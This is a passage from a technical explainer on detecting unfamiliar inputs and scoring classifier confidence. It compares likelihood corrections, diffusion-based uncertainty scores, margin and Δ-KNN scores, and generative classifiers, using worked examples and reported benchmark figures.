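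Progress so far gives little reason to think better models will be enough. On 64-by-64 ImageNet pictures, *Learning Energy-Based Models from Stochastic Interpolants using Spatiotemporal Differences* lists 3.81 bits per dimension for Glow, 3.31 for flow matching and 2.99 for a newer flow called TarFlow (lower is better). Yet flow matching's AUROC of 0.105 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers is barely above the 0.064 that Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) cite for Glow in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* These models are still far from perfect, so the comparison can't show what a perfect one would do, but it does give anyone building a gate today a reason not to wait for better models.

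A better fit can even make detection worse. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* gives an example in which familiar data follow a Gaussian centred on 0 and unfamiliar data follow one centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. The perfect density model, centred on 0, correctly ranks about 86 percent of pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar point. A model wrongly centred on −10 ranks 92 percent correctly, because its density falls steadily towards the unfamiliar side, whereas the perfect model also gives low density to familiar points far to the left, where unfamiliar data almost never occur. The familiar data alone don't determine which side the unfamiliar data will come from, so several of the repairs use a second model or other outside information.

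The explanations behind the repairs also imply limits. Rejecting unusually high likelihoods helps with house numbers, but for CIFAR-10 against CelebA the likelihoods largely overlap, and Bomatter and colleagues measured an AUROC of only 0.421 for such a rule. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, corrects for entropy by changing the input instead of the score, adding stronger perturbations to inputs that look less like stored training examples.

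Bishop's original rule may still be a good choice outside images. Kim and colleagues tested it on 47 tabular datasets, where each case is a row of measurements. They trained a flow on half of the normal cases and scored the rest together with the anomalies. The plain likelihood had an average AUROC of 0.86, the highest of the 14 methods they compared, and was among the best two on 40 percent of the datasets. Consistent with the explanations above, they attribute this to lower dimension (most of the datasets have fewer than 100 features, compared with 3,072 for CIFAR-10) and weaker correlations between features.

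The study's result looks somewhat better than a new user should expect, for two reasons. The researchers chose each method's settings to give the best average AUROC on these same datasets. They also counted a failure only when most other methods did clearly better. This excluded the yeast dataset, where the likelihood ranked anomalies above normal cases more often than not, because most other methods failed on it too.

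## Corrected likelihood scores for unfamiliar inputs

Since 2019, researchers have proposed many replacements for Bishop's rule that still use a generative model but compute a different score. Most combine the likelihood with a second quantity, and several of the newest don't use the likelihood.

The results below are AUROC values. A score that ignores the input gets 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the score tends to rank familiar and unfamiliar inputs in the wrong order. Each pair lists the training data first, so "CIFAR-10 against house numbers" means the model was trained on CIFAR-10 and the house numbers are unfamiliar.

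### Dividing by a second likelihood

In 2019 Jie Ren and colleagues proposed dividing an input's likelihood by its likelihood under a background model, which they trained on altered copies of the training data. In logarithms, the score is

log p(x) − log p_background(x).

If an image consists of an independent background b and subject s, its log-likelihood is log p(b) + log p(s). If the alterations to the second model's training images damage the subjects but leave the backgrounds intact, both models give b about the same likelihood. Subtracting the second model's log-likelihood from the first's then leaves approximately log p(s) − log p_background(s). The method can work without real examples of unfamiliar data, but it requires training a second model and choosing how heavily to alter its training data.

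Joan Serrà and colleagues replaced the second model with an ordinary file compressor in 2020. Their score is the model's bits per dimension minus the bits per dimension of the compressed image file, and a high score marks the image as unfamiliar. The score is also a likelihood ratio, because a compressor that uses L bits for an image implicitly gives it a probability of about 2^−L. Suppose a house number takes 2.4 bits per dimension under the model and 3.2 as a PNG file, while a CIFAR-10 photograph takes 3.5 and 5.0. The scores are −0.8 and −1.5, so the house number now looks less familiar than the photograph, as it should. The correction needs no training, but it requires a compressor that suits the data, and many kinds of data have none.

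For text, a suitable second model often exists already. Developers usually start from a base language model, trained on a broad range of text, and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on text for a particular purpose. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024), Andi Zhang and colleagues score a text by

log p_fine-tuned(x) − log p_base(x),

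where each term adds up the log-probabilities of the text's tokens. The difference measures how much fine-tuning raised the likelihood of this text in particular.

A bank might fine-tune a model on customer questions. "How do I block my card?" might then have a probability of 2^−18 under the fine-tuned model and 2^−30 under the base model, a gain of 12 bits. "Happy birthday to you" might have 2^−13 under the fine-tuned model and 2^−10 under the base model, a loss of 3 bits. The fine-tuned model's likelihood alone would rank the birthday song as more familiar because it is a common phrase. The ratio of the two likelihoods corrects this. It requires running the text through both models, but no further training or examples of unfamiliar text. A developer who rents a fine-tuned model from someone else may not have access to the base model.

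### Likelihoods that are too high

Another approach uses a single model and treats unusually high likelihood as a warning sign too. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, test a batch of M inputs at once. They average −log p(x) over the batch and measure how far this is from the training set average, in either direction. They then draw many batches of M inputs from held-out familiar data and set the threshold at the distance that 99 percent of those batches stay below.

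The test detects unfamiliar images more reliably in larger batches. Suppose −log p(x) is normally distributed for both familiar and unfamiliar images, with the same standard deviation and with means one standard deviation apart. If the threshold lets through 95 percent of familiar cases, the test flags only 17 percent of unfamiliar images when they are tested individually. In batches of 25, the averages vary only a fifth as much, and the test flags 99.9 percent of unfamiliar batches. However, a gate usually has to decide about single cases, and batches help only if their members come from the same source.

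Nalisnick and colleagues also point out that, even with larger batches, the test can't detect a source whose typical inputs all fall within the model's own typical set. This is more likely for a model trained on varied data, because its typical set is larger.

Kamkari and colleagues address the thin regions described in the previous section, which have high density but contain almost no probability. Their gate accepts an input only if its likelihood and local intrinsic dimension are both high. In the example of the sheet and the thread, a point on the thread passes the likelihood threshold but fails on dimension, because the thread has one dimension and the sheet has two. The likelihood threshold is still needed to reject complicated unfamiliar images, whose dimension may be high.

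Measuring the dimension around an unfamiliar input is difficult because the model never generates samples there. For diffusion models, one estimator adds a little noise to the input many times and computes the gradient of the log density at each noisy copy. Near a thin region, these gradients point straight back towards it. Around a thread in a three-dimensional room, they span two independent directions, so the thread's dimension is 3 − 2 = 1.

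Kamkari and colleagues report that their method, which needs no second model or unfamiliar examples, matches or beats earlier detectors that use the same models. For a flow, the estimate requires the derivative of every output with respect to every input, which means over nine million numbers for a small colour image. Bomatter and colleagues consider this feasible for Glow but think it requires far too much computation for modern flow-matching models.

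### The early corrections on one model

Kim tested several of these scores on single images with the same kind of flow, ResFlow, so the differences below come from the scores, not the model.

| Familiar against unfamiliar | Likelihood | Background ratio | Compressed length | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against house numbers | 0.026 | 0.851 | 0.794 | 0.887 |
| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | 0.635 | 0.702 | 0.625 | 0.363 |
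| CelebA against CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 0.183 | 0.574 | 0.608 |
| MNIST against FashionMNIST | 0.979 | 0.087 | 0.341 | 0.969 |

Every correction fixes the well-known failure on house numbers, but each does worse than the plain likelihood on at least one other pair of datasets. On handwritten digits against clothing, the plain likelihood separates the two almost perfectly, while the background ratio ranks them almost entirely in the wrong order. Someone who chose a correction by its result on house numbers could therefore end up with a worse gate than Bishop's, which uses the plain likelihood.

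The results also depend on the model. For CelebA against house numbers, the compressed-length correction scored 0.800 in Kim's test and 0.077 in a test by Bomatter and colleagues, who used a flow-matching model.

### Adding noise to dissimilar images

Kim's own correction changes the image before the flow scores it. If simple images get high likelihoods because they have low entropy, adding random noise to them should lower those likelihoods. In a preliminary experiment, Kim added noise only to the house numbers, and the AUROC approached 1 once the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.01, or two to three steps on a 256-step brightness scale. A real gate can't do this, because it doesn't know which images are unfamiliar. The full method, Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM), uses similarity as a guide:

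1. An image classifier trained on ImageNet turns every familiar training image into a list of features, and the system stores these lists.
2. For a new image, the system computes the same features and finds the highest cosine similarity λ to any stored list. Identical features give λ = 1.
3. The system adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.4 × (1 − λ) to the image and computes the flow's likelihood of the result.

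SPEM scored 0.992 on CIFAR-10 against house numbers and 0.983 on CIFAR-10 against CelebA, far above every score in the table. But the classifier's features seem to account for most of this performance. Using λ alone as the score, without the flow, matched or beat SPEM on nine of ten pairs and trailed by 0.0003 on the other. Kim also discarded the image and gave the flow only noise of the chosen strength, which worked about as well. In that version, the flow only measures the noise strength set by the similarity score.

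To show that the likelihood can still contribute, Kim replaced the real similarities with random ones that separate familiar from unfamiliar images only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.76. SPEM then scored between 0.78 and 0.82. But the familiar images in this test were house numbers, and the plain likelihood of the unaltered images does much better on the same pairs, scoring at least 0.995.

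SPEM needs no examples labelled as unfamiliar, but its classifier was trained on over a million photographs of other things. The comparison with methods trained only on the familiar data is therefore rather uneven, and Kim does not claim that SPEM beats the similarity score.

### Testing the latent noise

A flow trained on CIFAR-10 should turn a familiar image into 3,072 numbers that look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian. Bomatter and colleagues test this with Signal in the Noise (SITN), a method that treats the numbers from one image as a sample of size 3,072.

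If each of the 3,072 latent numbers is either 1 or −1, the latent vector lies exactly √3,072 from the origin, on the shell where Gaussian samples concentrate. But a Gaussian sample would not consist of only these two values. SITN detects such cases with the Anderson-Darling statistic, which compares the sorted numbers with those expected from a Gaussian.

The Anderson-Darling statistic ignores the order of the numbers, so it can't detect when Gaussian draws have been sorted into increasing order. SITN therefore also computes the power spectrum, which measures the strength of repeating patterns at each frequency. For independent draws, the standard deviation of the spectrum is about equal to its mean, and patterns make it larger. SITN converts both statistics to percentiles among held-out familiar images and uses the larger one as its score, so an image scores as unfamiliar if either statistic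 is unusually high.

All methods used the same flow-matching model. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, SITN scored 0.946 against house numbers and 0.671 against CelebA. The strongest competing method on house numbers, which combines the likelihood with its two component terms, scored 0.802 against house numbers and 0.432 against CelebA. SITN also did well with CelebA as the familiar set, scoring 0.910 against CIFAR-10 and 0.986 against house numbers. It needs no unfamiliar examples, and computing both statistics takes negligible time compared with running the flow.

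The result for CelebA is still weak, since the score ranks about one in three pairs wrongly. SITN also flags some familiar photographs with plain backgrounds, because the network leaves traces of large flat areas in the latent numbers. These traces depend more on the network's design than on whether the image is familiar.

Flow matching trains a model to move between noise and data along straight lines, so a crooked path from input to noise might also indicate an unfamiliar input. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tried this with a speech synthesis model to find mispronounced speech sounds in recordings of 78 children reading aloud. They scored only the part of the recording that contained the sound and used the rest as context.

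The straightness of the path alone scored 0.516, barely better than chance. Comparing it with its value under a background condition, as in a likelihood ratio, raised the score to 0.738. The same correction raised the likelihood's score from 0.641 to 0.668. A method based on speech recognition scored 0.915, so the diagnostics are some way from practical use for this task. Cao and colleagues did not test them on anything else.

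### Uncertainty in diffusion models

A diffusion model contains a denoiser, which estimates the clean image behind a noisy one. One way to detect unfamiliar images is to add noise, run the denoiser and measure the reconstruction error. This method can miss some unfamiliar images, which are easy to reconstruct for much the same reason that simple images have high likelihood.

A small example shows the problem and a possible solution. Suppose the familiar data take only the values −1 and 1, equally often, and the noise has standard deviation 1. Given a noisy value y, the best denoiser outputs tanh(y), and the variance of the clean values that could have produced y is 1 − tanh²(y). Averaging over the noise gives the following.

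| Clean value | Reconstruction error | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (familiar) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0 (unfamiliar) | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The unfamiliar value has the smaller error because the denoiser averages between −1 and 1, so its output tends to be near 0. The variance ranks the two values correctly because it is highest in the middle, where it is least clear which familiar value the input came from.

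Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EigenScore*, use this variance as the score. For images the variance becomes a covariance matrix, and a standard identity says that

covariance = σ² × (derivative of the denoiser's output with respect to its noisy input),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. EigenScore nudges the noisy image slightly in several directions, observes how the output changes, and repeats this until it has found the three directions of greatest uncertainty. It adds up the variances along these directions, averages over 20 draws of noise, and combines several noise levels after putting them on a common scale.

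Across twelve pairs of datasets, EigenScore averaged 0.869, compared with 0.817 for the best reconstruction method. The likelihood from a diffusion model averaged 0.584, and subtracting the compressed length lowered the average to 0.576. EigenScore was especially good at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs in a hundred other categories. It scored 0.884 on this pair, and no competing method exceeded 0.618.

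These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the noise levels separately for each pair, using validation sets that included 500 unfamiliar images. With one fixed setting, the average was 0.834, and the score for CIFAR-100 against CelebA fell from 0.700 to 0.448. A developer who doesn't know what unfamiliar inputs will appear should expect results closer to those from the fixed setting.

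Shoushtari and colleagues also argue that a denoiser's average error must be larger on unfamiliar data. Their proof compares two denoisers on the same images, whereas a gate applies one denoiser to images from two sources. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, treat the second case and find that

error on unfamiliar data − error on familiar data = difference in difficulty + mismatch.

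The difference in difficulty compares how hard each dataset is for a denoiser trained on it, and it is negative when the unfamiliar data are easier. The mismatch is never negative. These two terms closely resemble those in the entropy identity for likelihoods, with difficulty in place of entropy. When CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were compared with house numbers, the mismatch offset only 18 to 51 percent of the difference in difficulty, so the house numbers had the lower error.

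The DUO method keeps the reconstruction error and adds a measure of sensitivity from inside the network. It nudges a noisy image in 32 random directions and records how strongly an intermediate layer responds. To choose the layer without unfamiliar examples, it rotates or flips familiar images and picks the layer whose sensitivity best separates the altered images from the originals. It sets the weights of the two measures in a similar way.

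DUO averaged 0.897 on the same twelve pairs, compared with 0.838 for EigenScore. It scored 0.986 on CIFAR-10 against house numbers. With a model of human faces at the larger size of 256 by 256 pixels, it scored 0.999 against both animal faces and microscope images. CIFAR-100 was harder, and DUO scored only 0.657 against CIFAR-10 and 0.544 against CelebA. Choosing the layer and noise levels using one unfamiliar dataset raised the CelebA score to 0.769, so rotations and flips are an imperfect substitute for real examples.

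DUO also needs much less computation than EigenScore. It runs the network 197 times per image, which takes 0.28 seconds on an Nvidia A100 processor, while EigenScore needs 7,000 runs and 9.48 seconds. Javid and colleagues measured nearly 191 seconds for a method that repeatedly erases and repaints parts of the image. Even 0.28 seconds may be too slow for screening inputs to a classifier that answers in a few milliseconds.

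### Comparing the newer detectors

| Method | Model | CIFAR-10 against house numbers | CIFAR-10 against CelebA | Unfamiliar examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | flow matching | 0.105 | 0.496 | none |
| SITN | flow matching | 0.946 | 0.671 | none |
| SPEM | ResFlow | 0.992 | 0.983 | none, but uses ImageNet features |
| EigenScore, fixed setting | diffusion | 0.778 | 0.866 | none |
| EigenScore, tuned | diffusion | 0.825 | 0.885 | 500 per pair |
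| DUO | diffusion | 0.986 | 0.872 | none |

Only rows with the same kind of model can be compared reasonably directly, because the choice of model can change the score a lot. On CIFAR-10 against house numbers, for example, the typicality test scored 0.714 with Glow, 0.790 with flow matching and 0.887 with ResFlow. The tests of EigenScore and DUO used only 500 familiar and 500 unfamiliar images per pair, so a difference of 0.01 between them could easily be chance.

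Image resizing can distort results even more. Bomatter and colleagues cite DiffPath, a diffusion method that scored 0.999 on CIFAR-10 against CelebA when its developers enlarged the smaller images to match the larger ones. Enlarging blurs images, and the method had apparently detected the blur. When the developers shrank the larger images instead, the score fell to 0.502.

If no unfamiliar examples are available for building a new image gate, DUO has the best evidence among the methods that learn only from familiar data. SITN is a sensible choice for someone who already has a flow. If a good pretrained feature extractor exists for the data, though, Kim's results suggest trying plain similarity to the training examples before any of these.

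### Familiar inputs with wrong answers

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would let through every wrong answer to a familiar input. This is easy to miss in the usual benchmarks, where withholding the answer to an unfamiliar input is always correct. For example, a classifier whose only labels are ten kinds of animals and vehicles can't be right about a picture of a house number.

Bomatter and colleagues also tested SITN on milder changes, using CIFAR-10 photographs with 19 kinds of artificial damage. It averaged 0.85, compared with 0.59 for the likelihood, and scored 0.97 at detecting JPEG compression. That is impressive detection, but a classifier may well recognise a ship in a compressed photograph, and a gate that stops such images would withhold many correct answers.

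Suppose a classifier gets 95 percent of 900 familiar inputs right and 60 percent of 100 unfamiliar ones. It makes 85 errors, an error rate of 8.5 percent. If a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs is used to withhold the answers to all 100, that removes 40 errors and 60 correct answers, and the error rate on the remaining answers falls to 5 percent. The remaining 45 errors are all on familiar inputs, so better detection can't prevent them.

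## Scoring the answer of a classifier

Unlike a check for unfamiliar inputs, scores computed from the classifier's own outputs depend on which label it chose and how far that label scored above the others. They take almost no extra computation, because the classifier has to produce those outputs anyway.

### Softmax probability, margin and energy

A neural classifier computes one number for each class, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest. The softmax function turns the logits l₁, …, l_K into probabilities that add up to 1:

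probability of class k = exp(l_k) / (exp(l₁) + … + exp(l_K)).

Suppose a photograph gets logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox. Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, so the probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Three common scores use these numbers:

- The maximum softmax probability is the largest of the probabilities, 0.84.
- The margin is the difference between the two highest logits, 4 − 2 = 2.
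- The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials, log 64.7 = 4.17.

Adding 10 to every logit would leave the softmax probability and the margin unchanged but raise the energy score to 14.17. Researchers proposed the energy score to detect unfamiliar inputs. It depends heavily on the overall level of the logits, which has little to do with how far the top class scored above the others.

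The softmax probability and the margin always rank inputs in the same order when there are two classes, but they can rank them differently when there are three or more. A second photograph with logits of 4, 1.8 and 1.8 has a larger margin (2.2) than the first but a smaller top probability (0.82), because two other classes share the remaining probability.

### The best possible score

To find out what an ideal score would be, Heng and Soh treat the gate's decision as a choice between two hypotheses, that the answer is correct and that it is wrong. Let p_c(x) be the density of input x among the inputs that the classifier answers correctly, and p_w(x) its density among those it answers wrongly. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics, then identifies the best gate. Among all gates that withhold a given share of the correct answers, the one that releases the fewest wrong answers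 accepts x whenever

p_c(x) / p_w(x) ≥ some threshold.

Any increasing function of this ratio works equally well, since it puts the inputs in the same order.

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) proves the lemma by assigning a loss to each kind of mistake. The gate with the lowest expected loss accepts exactly those inputs whose ratio exceeds a threshold set by the losses, and losses can be chosen to produce any threshold. If another gate withheld the same share of correct answers and released fewer wrong ones, its expected loss would be below the minimum, which is impossible.

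Suppose a classifier labels 80 percent of photographs correctly. The table shows the share of its correct answers and the share of its wrong answers that fall into each of four kinds of photograph. These shares take the place of densities.

| Photographs | Share of correct answers | Share of wrong answers | Ratio | Probability of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close-ups | 25% | 5% | 5.0 | 95% |
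| Snapshots | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 86% |
| Dim | 10% | 20% | 0.5 | 67% |
| Blurred | 5% | 35% | 0.14 | 36% |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule:

odds of a correct answer = (p_c(x) / p_w(x)) × accuracy / (1 − accuracy).

For close-ups this gives 5 × 0.8 / 0.2, or 20 to 1. The second factor, 0.8 / 0.2, is the same for every input, so the ratio ranks inputs in the same order as the probability of correctness, and a threshold on the ratio is equivalent to a threshold on that probability. Chow's rule with τ = 0.75 requires odds of at least 3 to 1, so the ratio must be at least 0.75 here. The gate releases the close-ups and snapshots, with a coverage of 77 percent and a selective risk of about 12 percent.

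This gate withholds 15 percent of the correct answers and 55 percent of the wrong ones. Withholding the answers for three fifths of the close-ups instead would remove the same share of correct answers but only 3 percent of the wrong ones. A familiarity score would favour snapshots over close-ups because snapshots are more common (56 percent of all the photographs, compared with 21 percent), even though the classifier is wrong more often on snapshots.

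### When softmax probability is enough

Heng and Soh prove that if a classifier's top probability always equals its true chance of being right on that input, the top probability ranks inputs exactly as the ratio does, and no other score computed from the same input can perform better. They show that the margin is also close to optimal if the classes below the top two have negligible probability.

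Poor calibration harms the ranking only when it differs between inputs. Suppose a confidence score of 0.90 corresponds to 95 percent accuracy on daylight photographs but 70 percent on night ones. The gate would release the answer for a night photograph scored 0.90 before the answer for a daylight one scored 0.88, although the daylight answer probably has a better chance of being correct.

The confidence of trained networks is often too high or too low. Many older image classifiers are overconfident, whereas *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) describes current models as underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. One advantage of using the logit margin to rank inputs is that the ranking stays the same when all logits are divided by the same positive number, as in temperature scaling. A ranking by softmax probability can change.

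### Learning from past mistakes

Heng and Soh propose two scores that estimate the ratio without relying on the classifier's probabilities. The scores use features, which are the numbers a network computes from an input in one of its last layers. Both scores need labelled examples, including some that the classifier got wrong.

The score called Δ-KNN uses nearest neighbours:

1. Run the classifier on labelled training examples and store their features in two groups, one for correct answers and one for wrong ones.
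2. For a new input, find the k nearest examples in each group. The experiments used k = 25.
3. Average the logarithms of the distances within each group, and subtract the average for correct answers from the average for wrong ones.

If the neighbours are all 2 units away in the correct group and 4 units away in the wrong group, the score is log 4 − log 2 = 0.69. This approximates the likelihood ratio because examples lie close together where density is high. In d dimensions, the volume of a ball grows as its radius to the power d, so if a ball of radius r is needed to capture k of N examples, the density is roughly proportional to k / (N × rᵈ). Dividing two such estimates and taking the logarithm gives d times the difference in log distance, plus a constant. The proof of optimality applies as the number of examples and k grow without limit, so it is only a guide to what happens with real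 data.

An input very far from all the stored examples is about equally far from both groups, so its Δ-KNN score is near zero no matter how unusual it is. This makes the score a poor substitute for a novelty check.

The other score, Δ-MDS, makes a stronger assumption about the features but needs only summary statistics:

1. Divide the training examples into correct and wrong answers as before, and within each group by true class.
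2. Compute the mean features of each class, and one covariance matrix for the whole group, which records how the features vary together.
3. For a new input, find the smallest squared Mahalanobis distance to any class mean in each group. This is a distance that counts less in directions where the group's features vary more.
4. Subtract the distance for the correct group from the distance for the wrong group.

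For a Gaussian, the squared Mahalanobis distance equals −2 times the log density plus a constant. If the features in each group are Gaussian, the difference therefore tracks the log of the ratio.

Heng and Soh also add a multiple of the margin to either score, choosing the weight so that neither term dominates. Their proof that this sum is optimal relies on a rather special assumption about how the densities combine, and its performance in practice is a better argument for using it. If either term already ranked inputs by the true ratio, adding the other could not improve the ranking.

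### Results on images and reviews

The main experiment, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, used CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by comparing it with text descriptions of the classes. The test images came from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, and from six variants of it: artistic renditions, sketches, photographs chosen because they are hard, objects in unusual settings, a newly collected test set, and images with severe blur, noise and other damage. The experiment mixed each variant with ordinary ImageNet images, so a good score also had to rank images from the variant against ordinary ones.

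The table gives the average AURC, multiplied by 100, for CLIP and three other classifiers. EVA is a large image model, ResNet-50 is a much older image model trained only on ImageNet, and DistilBERT is a small language model that classified Amazon reviews. Because the classifiers differ in accuracy and test data, only values within a column are comparable.

| Score | CLIP, 7 image sets | EVA, 4 image sets | ResNet-50, 4 image sets | DistilBERT, shifted reviews |
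|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 8.43 | 5.43 | 16.5 | 13.9 |
| Margin | 5.67 | 4.11 | 16.2 | 14.1 |
| Energy | 21.5 | 9.89 | 22.5 | 14.6 |
| Ordinary Mahalanobis | 11.3 | 5.60 | 39.9 | 22.2 |
| Ordinary nearest neighbour | 9.83 | 5.56 | 36.4 | 21.3 |
| Δ-MDS | 6.50 | 4.18 | 21.1 | 14.4 |
| Δ-KNN | 5.89 | 4.31 | 25.3 | 14.2 |
| Best combination | 5.01 | 3.86 | 15.8 | 13.6 |

For CLIP, the error rate averaged over all coverage levels falls from 8.4 percent with softmax probability to 5.0 percent with the best combination, Δ-KNN plus the margin. Most of this reduction comes from the margin, which needs no extra data.

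Comparing each distance score with its ordinary version gives the clearest support for the likelihood-ratio argument. The ordinary versions measure only how close an input is to the training examples, and for CLIP both did worse than softmax probability. Taking the classifier's mistakes into account lowered the nearest-neighbour score's AURC from 9.83 to 5.89, and it helped with every classifier in the table.

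The gains over softmax were much smaller for the other two models, which are older or smaller. With ResNet-50, Δ-MDS and Δ-KNN alone both did worse than softmax probability, and on the sketches softmax also beat the combinations. On both shifted and ordinary reviews, the best combination used softmax instead of the margin and improved the AURC by only 0.3.

The CLIP comparison may also be unfair to softmax. Heng and Soh take each logit to be the dot product of an image's features and a text's features. If both are scaled to length 1, as is usual with CLIP, every logit lies between −1 and 1. Without further rescaling, no class out of 1,000 can then get a probability as high as 1 percent. The results fit this explanation, since the softmax probability and the highest logit had the same AURC on ImageNet, 9.08. CLIP's usual softmax first multiplies the logits by a large constant, which might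 have narrowed the gap.

Δ-KNN needs only a modest amount of labelled data. With CLIP on ImageNet, combining it with the margin gave an AURC of 3.98 using all the labelled training images, 4.17 using a tenth of them and 4.58 using a hundredth. With about one image per class, the AURC was 4.81, practically the same as the margin alone at 4.83. Δ-MDS was just as stable down to a tenth of the data, but the AURC of its combination with the margin rose to 10.5 with a hundredth, because there were too few images to estimate a mean for every class. A developer with few labels should therefore start with the margin, and add Δ-KNN if it helps on examples set aside for testing.

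### Classifying with likelihoods

All these scores start from a classifier that learns label probabilities directly. A generative classifier instead learns p(x | y), how likely each input is for a given class, and gets the label probabilities from Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / Σ_j p(x | j) p(j),

where p(y) is how common the class is. When all classes are equally common, the answer is the class that gives the input the highest likelihood. This comparison avoids part of the house-number problem. Smooth textures raise an image's likelihood under every class, and whatever all classes share cancels out.

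In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) score each class for a text by putting a class token in front of the text and adding up the log-probabilities of the tokens that follow. This requires one model run per class. For images, they use a diffusion model. They add noise to the image, have the model estimate that noise given each class, and choose the class with the smallest average error over many noise samples.

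Generative classifiers can be overconfident even though they model the input. If the log-likelihoods of a 32 by 32 pixel colour image under two classes differ by only 0.01 bits per dimension, the total difference is about 31 bits, and Bayes' rule favours one class by almost two billion to one. A slight error in the class likelihoods can therefore produce a wrong answer with a stated probability close to 1.

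The likelihoods can also be unstable. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (Chen, Inouye and Gao, 2025) uses an autoregressive model that first converts an image into a sequence of discrete tokens. In one example, adding a little noise changed 69 percent of the tokens and noticeably altered the likelihood, although the two reconstructed images looked almost identical. Averaging the likelihood over ten noisy copies of the image raised accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes from 83.3 to 88.3 percent.

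### Is generative confidence more trustworthy?

Studies usually measure calibration by expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) reports typical errors of 0.4 to 0.7 for the raw scores of a generative text classifier, where 0 is perfect. Such scores are too inaccurate to use as probabilities without correction, though they may still rank answers well.

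*Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) trained several kinds of text classifier from scratch. On movie-review sentences sorted into five grades of sentiment, a standard discriminative classifier was well calibrated with any amount of training data. A masked language model, which learns to fill in missing words and which the paper counts as roughly generative, was as well calibrated only when it had plenty of data. Among the largest models, the generative classifiers were more accurate when training examples were few, so a developer with little data may have to choose between more accurate answers and better-calibrated confidence values.

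The most favourable result comes from safety moderation. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built LLaDA-Guard, which decides whether a prompt or a reply is unsafe by computing

log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe).

One safety classifier hides some of the words in a text and measures how well a language model restores them under each label. Its average calibration error over seven benchmarks was 0.088, compared with 0.138 for Qwen3Guard 8B, a discriminative model that was slightly better at ranking unsafe texts above safe ones. The advantage over the best-calibrated competitor, Llama Guard 3, was small. That model is also discriminative and had an error of 0.095.

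LLaDA-Guard is also not a purely generative classifier. Part of its training directly fits the difference above to the safe and unsafe labels, as in training a discriminative classifier, and this may account for much of its calibration. When Lek and colleagues ran the same trained model as a direct classifier, its average F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms, fell from 0.83 to 0.79. But they compared only detection performance, so this test does not show how much the likelihood comparison affects calibration.

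The best evidence for ranking comes from medicine. In *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty* (2025), Favero, Saremi and colleagues fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on skin lesions and chest X-rays. They let each draw of noise vote for a class and treated a divided vote as a sign of uncertainty. Withholding the most uncertain 45 percent of cases raised accuracy from 94.8 to 100 percent on the lesions and from 85 to 95 percent on the X-rays.

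These reductions in error are useful, but they do not show that a generative classifier makes a better gate. On the same X-rays, a ResNet-50 was right in 91.6 percent of cases without withholding any answers. By withholding some, it might well reach 95 percent while sending far fewer patients' images to a doctor.

There is stronger evidence that generative classifiers are more accurate on some shifted data. Li and colleagues compared them with four discriminative training methods on five benchmarks where a misleading clue, such as the background behind a bird, usually goes with the right label. On the cases where the clue fails, the generative classifiers were the most accurate on all five benchmarks. Their lead over the best discriminative method ranged from half a percentage point, on hair colour in celebrity photographs, to more than 46 points, on the birds. But their overall accuracy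 on a set of online comments was 79.8 percent, compared with 90.6 percent for standard discriminative training.

The advantage depends on the data and the model. In a simulation by Li and colleagues, a simple generative classifier ignored the misleading clue when the genuine one was reliable, but did worse than logistic regression when the genuine clue was noisy. Chen and colleagues found no general robustness advantage for their autoregressive classifier, and suspect the benefit comes from training on denoising. Even that explanation is uncertain, because *CNS-Bench* (2025) found that a diffusion classifier lost 10.6 points of accuracy when images gained snow or a cartoon style, compared with 7 and 5 points for two discriminative models.

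### The cost of comparing every class

A generative classifier has to evaluate the input under each possible label, and a diffusion model must repeat each evaluation many times to get a reliable estimate. Chen and colleagues measured the computation per image on 100 ImageNet classes.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Billions of operations per image |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.9% | 4.1 |
| Diffusion classifier | 90.3% | 415,056 |
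| Improved autoregressive classifier | 89.3% | 4,649 |

The diffusion classifier needed about 100,000 times as much computation as ResNet-50 and was slightly less accurate. The autoregressive classifier avoids most of this computation by representing an image from coarse to fine. It uses the coarse tokens to narrow 100 classes to 10, the full image to narrow those to 3, and noisy copies of the image to choose among the last 3. It still needs over 1,000 times as much computation as ResNet-50.

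The amount of computation is more manageable when there are only two possible labels. Favero and colleagues' method took 3.72 seconds per medical image on an Nvidia A100 processor, which is acceptable if the alternative is a specialist's time. LLaDA-Guard normally scores three sets of hidden words under each of two labels, so it makes six evaluations where a direct classifier makes one. The extra computation could be expensive for a service that screens every message.

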